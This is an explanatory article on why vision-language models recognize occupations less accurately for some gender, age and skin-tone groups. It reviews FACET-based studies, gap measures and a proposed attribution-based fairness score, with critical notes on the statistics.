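# Why vision-language models are less accurate for some demographic groups, and whether visual attention explains it

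## What does an accuracy gap between groups mean?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. One common use is visual question answering, in which someone gives the model a photograph and a question, such as "Is there a nurse in the image?", and the model answers yes or no. The right answer depends on the occupation of the person in the photograph, not their gender, age or skin tone. Researchers call such a question neutral and call gender, age and skin tone sensitive attributes.

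An accuracy gap is the difference in how often a model is right about two groups on the same question. *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, some commercial and some open, on questions about occupations and found gaps by gender, skin tone and age in nearly all of them. If a photo archive tags its pictures with a model that misses male nurses more often than female nurses, a search for nurses will return too few men.

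### From photograph to answer

Much of the research on these gaps uses LLaVA, a family of open models that first appeared in 2023. They are small and old by the standards of 2026, but anyone can download them and inspect their computation, which isn't possible with commercial models. *Imp* (2024) describes LLaVA-1.5 as made up of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a man in scrubs, with the question about a nurse. The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 square patches, 576 in all. The vision encoder, a model called CLIP that learned by matching pictures to their captions, turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of sleeve can already contain information about the face above it. The connector,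 a small two-layer network, then converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for words, producing 576 image tokens, one per patch. The words of the question also become tokens, and the language model receives them after the image tokens.

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next in the LLaVA models. The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to every token's vector: the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on that token alone. Information about the scrubs can therefore reach the word "nurse" only through attention. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the image comes before the question, so the image tokens contain nothing about the question. They are the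 same whether the user asks about a nurse or a dog, and the model selects information from them when the question's tokens draw on them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and it answers "yes" if that word scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues traced how image information reaches the answer by blocking attention between chosen sets of tokens at chosen layers and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. The question's tokens took in general information about the whole image in the lower layers, then information about the objects relevant to the question in the middle layers. The higher layers passed the combined result to the final position. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), which studied longer answers, also places most of the image's influence in intermediate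 layers. Zhang and colleagues analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results don't show whether information takes the same route when a model makes an error, such as missing a nurse.

The developers of LLaVA-1.5 first trained the connector alone, then trained the connector and the language model together, leaving the vision encoder, CLIP, unchanged. An association between nurses and women could therefore come from the captions used to train CLIP, the text used to train the language model, or the question-and-answer examples used in the second stage.

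### Attention weight and attribution map

People speak loosely of "where the model looks". Two different quantities hide behind the phrase, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

An attention weight is a number inside the model. Each layer runs attention in several parallel units called heads, and in each head every token *i* has a weight on every token *j* that it may draw on:

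weight(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), where s_ij = (query_i · key_j) / √d

The head computes the query and key vectors, each of length *d*, from the tokens. The weights for each token *i* add up to 1, so each weight is a share of the total. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 separate weights between the word "nurse" and any one patch. A single attention map shows either a selection of these weights or an average of them.

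A token can receive a large share of the attention and still have little effect, because the head multiplies each attention weight by a vector it computes from the source token. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.40 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4. Their contributions are 0.04 and 0.20, so the second patch contributes five times as much with an eighth of the weight. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models regularly give high attention weights to certain image tokens, mostly in the background, whose positions stay the same whatever the word. Blocking the text from drawing on these tokens barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it considerably. A heat map of raw attention weights can therefore be brightest on a patch of wall that has almost no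 effect on the answer.

An attribution map starts from the other end. It takes the answer and estimates how much each image region contributed to it, usually from gradients. A gradient measures how much the score for "yes" would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. The version that matters most for this subject is the one that Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, used. At a given layer, every token's vector has the same set of components, or channels. Ji and colleagues take the gradient of the answer's score with respect to each channel and average it over the tokens, which gives the channel a weight c_k. The attribution of token *i* is then

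A_i = max(0, Σ_k c_k · F_ik)

where F_ik is the value of channel *k* at that token. A patch scores high if it is strongly active in channels that, on average, push the answer's score upwards. The last step is to average A_i over a few middle layers.

That formula contains no attention weights. This is easy to miss because Ji and colleagues write of models allocating "attention" to regions, and *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes LLaVA-CAM, the method Ji and colleagues extend, as a combination of gradient-based maps and attention maps. Attribution maps also have limits. Each map applies to one answer, so the maps for "yes" and "no" on the same photograph can differ. The formula sets negative values to zero, which hides regions that counted against the answer. A gradient describes the effect of a slight change, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the region were missing altogether. Removing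 the region and asking the question again tests that directly.

### FACET, the photographs behind most of the numbers

The most widely used test set is *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), which researchers at Meta published for evaluation only. It contains 31,702 photographs with labels for 49,551 people. Each person belongs to at least one of 52 classes, mostly occupations, sports and pastimes, such as nurse, guitarist, skateboarder and backpacker.

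The team started with a much larger image collection and searched the captions for words related to each class. Human annotators then removed about 80% of the candidates. The team didn't use image-recognition models for this step because a model that fails to recognize male nurses would have removed them from the test. Annotators then drew a box around every person who fitted one of the classes and gave each a primary class, plus a secondary one if the case was ambiguous. The paper's example is a person in scrubs, who could be a doctor or a nurse.

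The sensitive attributes in FACET record how a person looked to an annotator. For gender, annotators chose between more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes, and a presentation outside the two. For age, they chose between younger (under 25), middle (25 to 65) and older (over 65). Lighting changes how skin tone looks, and annotators' own skin tone can affect their judgement, so three annotators rated each person on the ten-tone Monk scale, each picking at least two neighbouring tones. The dataset keeps their combined tally. Gustafson and colleagues warn against reading skin tone as race. Researchers who use FACET usually merge the ten tones into light, medium and dark, and they choose their own cut-offs.

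Annotators could also answer that they could not tell, so 11% of the people have no gender label and 21% have no age label. The groups are also very unequal in size, with about 67% of the people labelled male and 21% female. Annotators labelled 535 of the 1,124 nurses as female, 322 as male and 3 as outside the binary. Only 24 nurses are labelled "older", so one extra mistake changes that group's result by about four percentage points.

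### Recall and the two gap measures

Recall is the share of images that truly show something in which the model says so:

recall = (nurse photographs with the answer yes) / (all nurse photographs)

In an invented example, a test has 120 photographs of female nurses and 80 of male nurses, and the model answers yes for 108 of the women and 60 of the men. Its recall is 0.90 for women and 0.75 for men. Wu and colleagues calculate the recall difference as male minus female, which here gives −0.15. The minus sign means that the model misses men more often.

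With three or more groups there are several differences to choose from. Ji and colleagues take the largest, and call it Acc Diff:

Acc Diff = the largest value of |Acc_i − Acc_j| over all pairs of groups

If the accuracy on nurses is 0.88 for younger people, 0.84 for middle-aged people and 0.70 for older people, Acc Diff is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. You can't tell from this number which group had the lowest accuracy or how accurate the model was on the group in between. For gender, which has only two groups in their data, Ji and colleagues keep the sign and compute male minus female. Accuracy equals recall here as long as every photograph counted shows a nurse.

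Chance affects the two measures differently. If a model is equally good at recognising nurses of all ages, its measured accuracy will still differ a little between age groups, because each figure comes from a limited number of photographs. The signed difference is then about as likely to be negative as positive. Acc Diff cannot be negative, so chance alone makes it positive, and typically larger when a group is small. An Acc Diff of 0.05 on a class with two dozen older people is therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

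Gustafson and colleagues use recall because it requires only photographs of people whose attributes are known. If a model reports a nurse who is not there, it is often unclear which gender or age group the error should count against. They also compute recall separately for each class, because a model that recognises nurses better when they are women and gardeners better when they are men could show no gap on average.

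Recall ignores false alarms, so a model that answers yes to everything has perfect recall for every group and a gap of zero. When Wu and colleagues asked about the occupation in 5,481 FACET photographs, the smallest LLaVA model answered yes 5,164 times. A model that rarely answers no has little room to show a gap. A model can also have higher recall for one group because it answers yes more readily for that group, even if its recognition is no better. Gustafson and colleagues saw signs of this in CLIP, the model family that supplies LLaVA's vision encoder. Its recall for retailers was 17 points higher when the person looked female, but it also too often labeled women in other occupations as retailers.

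### Two other things called bias

An accuracy gap on a neutral question is different from stereotyped description, though the two are easy to confuse. A model could describe female nurses as "caring" and male nurses as "confident" but recognise 85% of each group. Its descriptions would be stereotyped, but it would have no accuracy gap. A second model could describe both groups in the same words but recognise 90% of the women and 75% of the men. Testing only descriptions or only recall would catch the problem in one model and miss it in the other.

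Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) make a related argument about text-only models in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They distinguish association bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model represents words for different groups, from equal performance across groups of users. In their thought experiment, a program labels sentences from northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners as positive, negative or neutral. Each group uses another group's name as a negative word, and southerners use "northern", so the program learns to associate "northern" with negative sentiment. Removing that association would make the program misclassify southerners' sentences without helping northerners, who never use the word. Cabello and colleagues also found no correlation between standard measures of association bias and equal performance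 in widely used language models.

The result supports measuring the two separately, but it only partly applies to photographs. The groups in the thought experiment are the people who write the sentences, whereas in visual question answering they are the people in the picture. An association between "nurse" and "woman" could therefore cause mistakes much more directly in visual question answering, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

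Errors in guessing a person's gender or race are a separate kind of error, because the sensitive attribute is itself the answer. Wu and colleagues also tested this, using a collection of face photographs called UTKFace. The largest LLaVA model they tried identified men and women almost equally well, with recall of 0.973 and 0.972. On FACET, the same model's recall for nurses was 23 points lower for men than for women. The two tests use different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but a model can clearly identify men and women about equally well and still miss male nurses much more often than female nurses.

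### What could produce the gap

Ji and colleagues propose that, for the groups on which it is less accurate, the model relies more on regions that reveal gender, age or skin tone, such as the face, and less on regions relevant to the question, such as clothing. Alternatively, the model may have learned in training to link "nurse" with women, so that signs that a person is male lower its score for "yes", whichever regions they appear in. The photographs may also differ between groups, for instance if the male nurses more often wear clothes that would suit a doctor. Annotators may have mislabelled one group more often than another, in which case some of the model's "mistakes" are correct answers. The wording of the question may also push the model towards "yes" or "no" more strongly for one group than for another.

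## How large are the gaps by gender, age and skin tone?

The most detailed figures come from Wu and colleagues, who showed nine vision-language models 5,481 photographs from FACET, each of one person. The photographs cover 13 of FACET's 52 classes: gardener, craftsman, laborer, skateboarder, prayer (someone praying), guitarist, singer, dancer, retailer, nurse, student, gymnast and horseman. They chose classes that had enough photographs and were among the most lopsided between men and women. Gender gaps are likely in such classes, so the results may not hold for the other 39.

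The groups differ a lot in size, with 3,821 men and 1,660 women, 2,402 people with light skin and 325 with dark skin, and 1,286 young people and 468 old ones. Two of the nine models are commercial, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other seven are open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also tested CLIP and ViT, two older image models that can classify pictures but can't hold a conversation.

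Each vision-language model answered two kinds of question about the same photographs. For the list question, it had to pick one label for the person from all 52 FACET classes. The yes/no question was always about the person's actual class (for example, "Is there a nurse in the image?"), so the right answer was always "yes", and the other options were "no" and "unknown".

### Recall when the model picks from a list

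Recall on the list question was as follows.

| Model | Male | Female | Light skin | Dark skin | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.712 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.619 | 0.775 | 0.699 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.737 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.649 | 0.802 | 0.694 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 0.504 | 0.515 | 0.551 | 0.375 | 0.572 | 0.393 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 0.626 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.523 | 0.733 | 0.519 |
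| ShareGPT4V (7B) | 0.551 | 0.598 | 0.614 | 0.382 | 0.644 | 0.509 |
| ShareGPT4V (13B) | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| MiniCPM-V (8B) | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.704 | 0.529 | 0.729 | 0.609 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 0.656 | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.529 | 0.768 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.2-V (11B) | 0.591 | 0.609 | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.652 | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 0.574 | 0.548 | 0.607 | 0.437 | 0.627 | 0.472 |
| ViT | 0.496 | 0.516 | 0.543 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.336 |

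GPT-4o's recall was 0.747 for people with light skin and 0.619 for people with dark skin. It was 0.775 for young people and 0.699 for old people. In all eleven models, recall falls from light to medium to dark skin, and from young to middle-aged to old. The gender gaps are much smaller, and eight of the nine vision-language models have higher recall for women.

Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for this table, but the group sizes allow a rough calculation. For GPT-4o, the 95% range is about 0.07 to 0.18 for the skin-tone gap and 0.03 to 0.12 for the age gap. The gender gap of 0.03 is barely distinguishable from zero. The agreement between eleven models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all were tested on the same 325 photographs of people with dark skin. If those photographs happen to be harder, every model will do worse on them.

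All nine vision-language models have higher overall recall than ViT, but they also have a wider gap between light and dark skin.

Wu and colleagues also report much larger gaps in F1, a score that combines recall with false alarms. GPT-4o's F1 is 0.57 for light skin and 0.09 for dark skin, but this difference mostly reflects group size. The published GPT-4o values match a calculation that counts every correct answer about another group as a false alarm, which gives a small group a low F1 even if the model recognizes its members well.

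### The same photographs with a yes/no question

The gaps changed with the question, in some cases completely. In the next table, a positive number means higher recall for the group named first.

| Model | Male − female, list | Male − female, yes/no | Light − dark, list | Light − dark, yes/no | Young − old, list | Young − old, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
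| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| ShareGPT4V (7B) | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.23 | +0.02 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| ShareGPT4V (13B) | −0.04 | +0.07 | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| MiniCPM-V (8B) | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
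| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-V (11B) | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.12 | −0.02 |

With the yes/no question, GPT-4o's skin-tone gap fell from 0.13 to about 0.01, which could easily be due to chance. Its gender gap reversed, from 0.03 in favor of women to 0.11 in favor of men, which is far too large to be due to chance. All nine models shifted towards men. The age gap shrank in every model but still favored young people in eight of the nine.

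The list results suggest that these models have a serious problem with skin tone and almost none with gender, while the yes/no results suggest nearly the reverse. Both gaps depend on the question the model is asked, so a figure means little unless it is quoted with its question.

### Gaps within occupations

With the list question, GPT-4o's recall for nurses was 0.34 lower for men than for women, but its recall for guitarists was 0.17 higher for men. Such gaps largely cancelled out across all the photographs, and the overall gap was −0.03. The table below gives the range of male-minus-female gaps across the nine models for seven of the classes.

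| Class | List question | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.37 to −0.06 | −0.33 to −0.08 |
| Dancer | −0.31 to −0.05 | −0.29 to −0.05 |
| Retailer | −0.24 to +0.02 | −0.17 to −0.05 |
| Singer | −0.15 to −0.06 | −0.04 to +0.01 |
| Craftsman | −0.30 to +0.07 | +0.05 to +0.23 |
| Skateboarder | +0.02 to +0.11 | +0.02 to +0.17 |
| Guitarist | +0.06 to +0.30 | +0.06 to +0.21 |

Every model missed male nurses and male dancers more often than female ones, and female skateboarders and female guitarists more often than male ones, whichever question it was asked. These are the most stable results in the study. For craftsmen, all nine models missed women more often on the yes/no question, but the direction of the gap varied among models on the list question.

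The occupation figures also cast doubt on the skin-tone gap. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of guitarists and 50% of laborers, whatever their skin tone. If three quarters of the light-skinned people in a test are guitarists and the rest are laborers, its recall for them is 0.80. If the proportions are reversed for dark-skinned people, its recall for them is 0.60. The model shows a gap of 0.20 even though its recall within each occupation is the same for both groups.

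Much of the overall skin-tone gap in FACET probably comes from which occupations the dark-skinned people in the photographs have. Wu and colleagues list the skin-tone gap in each of the 13 classes for eight of the models. On the list question, GPT-4o had higher recall for light skin in six classes and for dark skin in seven. Its 13 gaps average about 0.00 when each class counts equally, while its overall gap is 0.13. Across the eight models, these averages range from 0.00 to 0.06, while the overall gaps range from 0.12 to 0.23.

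This average is rough because it gives a class with a handful of dark-skinned people the same weight as a class with many. It also doesn't rule out real gaps in particular classes. GPT-4o's recall was 0.22 higher for light-skinned dancers than for dark-skinned ones, and 0.16 higher for light-skinned nurses. With the yes/no question, GPT-4o's average across classes is +0.04, larger than its overall gap of +0.01, so the mix of occupations can make the overall gap smaller as well as larger.

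The age gap has the same weakness. For skateboarders, the difference between young and old on the list question is between 0.93 and 1.00 in all eight models, most likely because the test contains hardly any old skateboarders. The gaps for students are also very large in most models. Across the other eleven classes, the average gap is −0.01 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.08 overall, and +0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 0.11 overall.

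### A test with equal numbers of men and women

More than two thirds of the people in the photographs are men, so Wu and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had caused the gender gaps. They drew random samples with equal numbers of men and women (500, 1,000 or 1,500 of each), 20 times for each size, and computed the gap on the yes/no question. The gaps persisted, and in all nine models the averages stayed within about 0.01 of the gap on the full set. GPT-4o's gap, for example, was 0.109 on the full set and averaged 0.113, 0.102 and 0.109 at the three sample sizes.

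This result is less informative than it sounds, because randomly sampling fewer men can't systematically widen or narrow the gap. Recall is an average within a group, so a random sample of the men has, on average, the same recall as all the men, only with more noise. To detect an effect of the mix of occupations, the test needed samples with the same share of each occupation, such as nurses or guitarists, for both genders. Wu and colleagues describe no such matching.

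### Newer models on other tasks

The nine vision-language models in these tables date from 2023 and 2024. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models, but none repeats the FACET occupation test, so their results can't be added to the tables.

The closest match is *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026), which measured accuracy on four collections of photographs of people. Two of its tasks, judging whether a person has wavy hair and whether a person's face is visible, are neutral questions in the sense used here. For both, it compared men with women. Accuracy is in percentages and gaps are in percentage points.

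| Model | Wavy hair, accuracy | Wavy hair, gap | Visible face, accuracy | Visible face, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 44.8 | 20.8 | 58.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 68.8 | 4.7 | 68.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 74.0 | 4.5 | 57.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 83.7 | 7.6 | 67.5 | 3.8 |

The gaps are reported without a sign, so they don't show whether the models did worse on men or on women. For the visible-face question, the right answer is "no" for about 67% of the photographs, so a program that always said no would do about as well as the best model in the table. If a model's accuracy is near that level, its gap may mostly reflect a difference in how often men's and women's faces are visible in the photographs.

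For comparison, Tan and colleagues trained a conventional image classifier on each task. On wavy hair, it reached 86.6% accuracy with a gap of 6.8 points. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 had slightly smaller gaps but were much less accurate.

In the other two tasks, the models had to identify a sensitive attribute itself. All four models identified gender with about 97% accuracy, and the difference in accuracy between white people and everyone else was at most 2.4 points. They identified ethnicity with 57% to 67% accuracy, and the gap between men and women ranged from 1.8 to 6.4 points.

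Face verification is less similar to the question about the nurse. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters by giving them two face images and asking for a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the images were to show the same person. It reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the model wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. This measures accuracy, but the paper compares groups by ethnicity and gender, not skin tone or age.

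Among the eight models with usable scores, the ethnic group with the highest error rate depended on the test set. White people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models on the IJB-C test set, while African people had the highest in all eight on RFW. Qwen2.5-VL (7B), for example, had an error rate of 11.1% for white people and 9.2% for African people on IJB-C, compared with 34.5% and 40.9% on RFW. Gender could be compared only on IJB-C, where the gaps were between 0.1 and 3.8 points and women had the higher error rate in seven of the eight models.

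Öztürk and colleagues also warn that a model can have similar error rates across groups because it performs poorly on all of them. On RFW, Ovis1.5 wrongly accepted pairs at nearly equal rates across the ethnic groups, but only because it was close to guessing, with an error rate of 49%.

### Naming a person's gender, age or skin tone

Two more studies from 2026 measured how accurately models name the sensitive attribute itself, which is separate from the gap on neutral questions. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) compared a Gemini model with open models from the Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, using 120 images per group. All four identified gender with at least 95% accuracy. Age was much harder. The open models estimated age to within five years for only 8% to 32% of people over 70. The skin-tone task used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from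 type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). For type 5, the three open models were right 0%, 5% and 37% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini.

The other study, *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), tested diffusion models, which produce an answer by gradually filling in blanks instead of writing one word after another. One model was 13 points more accurate at naming a person's gender for women, and another was 23 points more accurate for men. Cropping can affect these gaps as much as the choice of model. When the photographs showed more of the area around the face, the first gap fell to 6 points and the second almost disappeared.

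### FairLens, which measures something other than accuracy

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 1,505 cropped photographs of faces. The questions concern hiring, policing and healthcare. Many, such as whether the person is a police officer or a suspect, can't be answered from the picture, so the right response is "cannot tell". The main measure, soundness, is how often a model gives that response when it should and otherwise follows the facts stated in the question. The paper reports soundness for each model and each domain, not by demographic group.

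They do compare how often a model gives each group an answer that would harm the person, such as "suspect" or a refusal to interview a qualified candidate. Averaged over the models, the gaps were small: 1.8 to 2.2 points by gender, 1.9 to 3.4 by race and 1.2 to 2.1 by age, depending on the domain. GPT-5.2 had the smallest average gap, 0.2 points, and a soundness of 77%. Llama-3.2-Vision had a soundness of only 22%, and it gave a definite answer 99% of the time when a question about someone's role or status could not be answered from the image, almost equally often for every group.

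A gap of a few percentage points can be a large ratio. Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers about hiring for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women, a gap of only 2.7 points, but the rate for men was more than four times as high. But some of the ratios are based on very few harmful answers. InternVL3's rate of harmful answers on healthcare was nine times as high for Black people as for Asian people, but the rate for Asian people was 0.1%, or about one answer in a thousand, so a second harmful answer would have roughly halved the ratio.

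GPT-5.2's small gap therefore doesn't show that it recognizes male and female nurses equally well. A model could decline to guess anyone's profession from a face and still fail to recognize male nurses in full photographs.

### Flagship models of 2026

A brief search found no figures by gender, age or skin tone for the accuracy of 2026's flagship models on photographs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in a set of evaluations that includes bias, but that comparison doesn't give accuracy by group. The detailed figures all come from older models and may not describe current ones. More accurate models could have smaller gaps because they make fewer mistakes. For example, if a model recognizes at least 98% of nurses in every group, the gap between any two groups on that class can't exceed two percentage points.

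### Where the studies agree and disagree

Larger models don't reliably have smaller gaps. When Tan and colleagues averaged over their datasets, the gap for LLaVA-1.6 rose from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 34 billion, while for Gemma 3 it fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion to 3.2 at 27 billion. One of the five datasets in that average shows birds, not people, but the larger model didn't have smaller gaps on FACET either. The larger LLaVA-1.5 had about the same skin-tone gap as the smaller one on the list question, and a slightly larger age gap.

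The group that fares worst differs between studies. It depends on the test set in face verification, on how the question is worded in the FACET results, and on how the photograph is cropped when models name a person's gender. The gaps by skin tone and age also look much less certain once the mix of occupations is taken into account.

The gender gaps within occupations are the best-supported result, because each gap favors the same gender in all nine models and with both questions. The models miss female guitarists more often than male ones, but they miss male nurses more often than female ones. An explanation therefore has to involve the combination of gender and occupation, not just a general weakness at recognizing what women are doing.

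## What links lower accuracy to attention on sensitive features?

Ji and colleagues proposed an explanation that involves both gender and occupation. In their account, LLaVA draws more on the face and less on the scrubs when a nurse is a man than when the nurse is a woman. The pattern is reversed for referees, whom the models recognize better when they are men.

To test this, they devised a fairness score, which measures how little the image tokens behind a neutral answer reveal about the person's gender, age or skin tone. In every comparison in their results tables, the group with the lower accuracy also has the lower fairness score. This is a correlation, however, and photographs in which the occupation is hard to see could also produce it.

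### How the fairness score works

The test starts with a person cropped from a FACET photograph and a neutral question about their occupation. Ji and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question, such as "Is there a nurse visible in the provided picture?", and picked one at random for each input so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. Cropping removes most other people from the picture, which matters because a later question asks about gender. It also removes much of the background, such as a hospital ward or a sports ground, so the model has to rely on the person's clothes, posture and whatever they are holding.

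The next step is the attribution map, which gives each image token *i* a value A_i for its estimated contribution to the answer. Ji and colleagues average the map over layers 10 to 12 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter models and layers 10 to 14 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter models. They then keep the tokens whose value is above a threshold τ and call them the key tokens:

K = {i : A_i > τ}

The model now gets a question about the sensitive attribute, such as "Is there a man in this image?" or "Is there anyone with dark skin tone in the image?" It answers once with all the image tokens and once with only the key tokens, which are the ones behind its answer about the nurse. If it can identify the nurse as a man from the whole image but not from the key tokens, the key tokens contain little information about gender; if it can do so from both, they contain a lot.

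The procedure also includes a counterfactual check. A "yes" means little on its own, because LLaVA models often answer "yes" whatever the question. A "yes" to "Is there a man?" is more informative if the model also outputs "no" for "Is there a woman?"

Six scoring rules turn the answers, and the model's confidence in them, into a fairness score that Ji and colleagues describe as lying between −1 and +1. A higher score means that the key tokens reveal less. The logic is easier to see in a simplified version, which replaces the six rules with one subtraction:

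simplified score = p_all − p_key

Here p_all is the probability the model gives the person's recorded gender when it has all the image tokens, and p_key is the probability when it has only the key tokens. In an invented example, the key tokens for a photograph of a male nurse lie mostly on his face. The model gives "man" a probability of 0.98 with all the tokens and 0.93 with the key tokens, so the score is 0.05. For a female nurse, the key tokens lie mostly on her scrubs and stethoscope. The model gives "woman" a probability of 0.97 with all the tokens but only 0.58 with the key tokens, which is not much better than a guess, so the score is 0.39.

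Ji and colleagues average the real scores within each group and subtract:

fairness-score gap = average score of group *i* − average score of group *j*

For gender, they subtract the women's average fairness score from the men's, as they do for accuracy. If the two photographs in the example stood for all nurses, the fairness-score gap would be 0.05 − 0.39 = −0.34. If the explanation is right, the accuracy gap should have the same sign, here negative, because the model should also recognize male nurses less often. For age and skin tone, they subtract the fairness score of the least accurate group from that of the most accurate one, so the result should always be positive if the explanation is right.

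### The results for gender

The study covers four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. The data cover 51 occupational categories, and the gender comparison uses only people labelled male or female. For each model and each attribute, the results tables list the 12 occupations with the largest accuracy gaps.

The gender table lists an accuracy gap and a fairness-score gap for 12 occupations in each of four models. The two gaps have the same sign in all 48 cases. The selection below is rounded to three decimals, and a positive number means men have the higher value.

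| Model | Occupation | Accuracy gap | Fairness-score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Referee | +0.123 | +0.132 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Nurse | −0.100 | −0.150 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Machinist | +0.235 | +0.007 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Referee | +0.051 | +0.211 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | Nurse | −0.162 | −0.105 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | Ballplayer | +0.148 | +0.112 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | Bartender | +0.133 | +0.102 |
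| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | Dancer | −0.123 | −0.019 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | Cheerleader | −0.112 | −0.147 |

The accuracy gaps and fairness-score gaps match much less well in size than in sign. In the larger LLaVA-1.5, the accuracy gap for machinists is more than four times the gap for referees. But the fairness-score gap is close to zero for machinists, and for referees it is among the larger values in the study.

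For the smaller LLaVA-1.6, the correlation between the sizes of the accuracy gap and the fairness-score gap is 0.62 across its 12 occupations. One occupation has the largest gap on both measures, with an accuracy gap of 0.40. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.16.

The gender table's value for dancers, −0.6253, may be a misprint, because the table lists occupations from the largest accuracy gap to the smallest and this value is out of order. A wrong digit wouldn't change its sign, so the count of 48 matches would still be correct.

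Ji and colleagues also show heatmaps that overlay the attribution on individual photographs. These illustrate the proposed contrast between faces and work clothes, but a few examples can't show how common that contrast is.

### The results for age and skin tone

The tables for age and skin tone contain another 96 pairs, and all 96 fairness-score gaps are positive, as the explanation predicts. But the sizes of the accuracy and fairness-score gaps again often don't match. For skin tone in the larger LLaVA-1.5, horsemen have an accuracy gap of only 0.028 but the largest fairness-score gap of the twelve, 0.173. Machinists have the largest accuracy gap, 0.132, and the smallest fairness-score gap, 0.016.

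The table gives the correlation between the sizes of the two gaps across the 12 occupations for each model, calculated from the published values. A value of 1 would mean that the two gaps rise in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean that their sizes are unrelated.

| Model | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.40 |
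| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With only 12 occupations, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and three of the eight correlations do. Picking the occupations with the largest accuracy gaps narrows the range of values, which tends to lower a correlation, so the correlation across all 51 occupations could be stronger. But in their conclusion, Ji and colleagues describe "strong correlations" with the accuracy gaps, which overstates the results in these tables. They are more accurate in their limitations section, where they write that the fairness score agrees with the accuracy gaps in sign but not in magnitude.

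### How much the matching signs show

Ji and colleagues report no significance tests, but luck can't plausibly explain so many matches. The 48 pairs in the age table aren't independent, because the four models are closely related, were given the same photographs and have many occupations in common. But the table contains 21 different occupations, and even if each counted only once, the chance of getting 21 matches from coin tosses would be about one in two million.

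Something systematic must therefore connect accuracy and the fairness score. It need not be the thing that Ji and colleagues propose.

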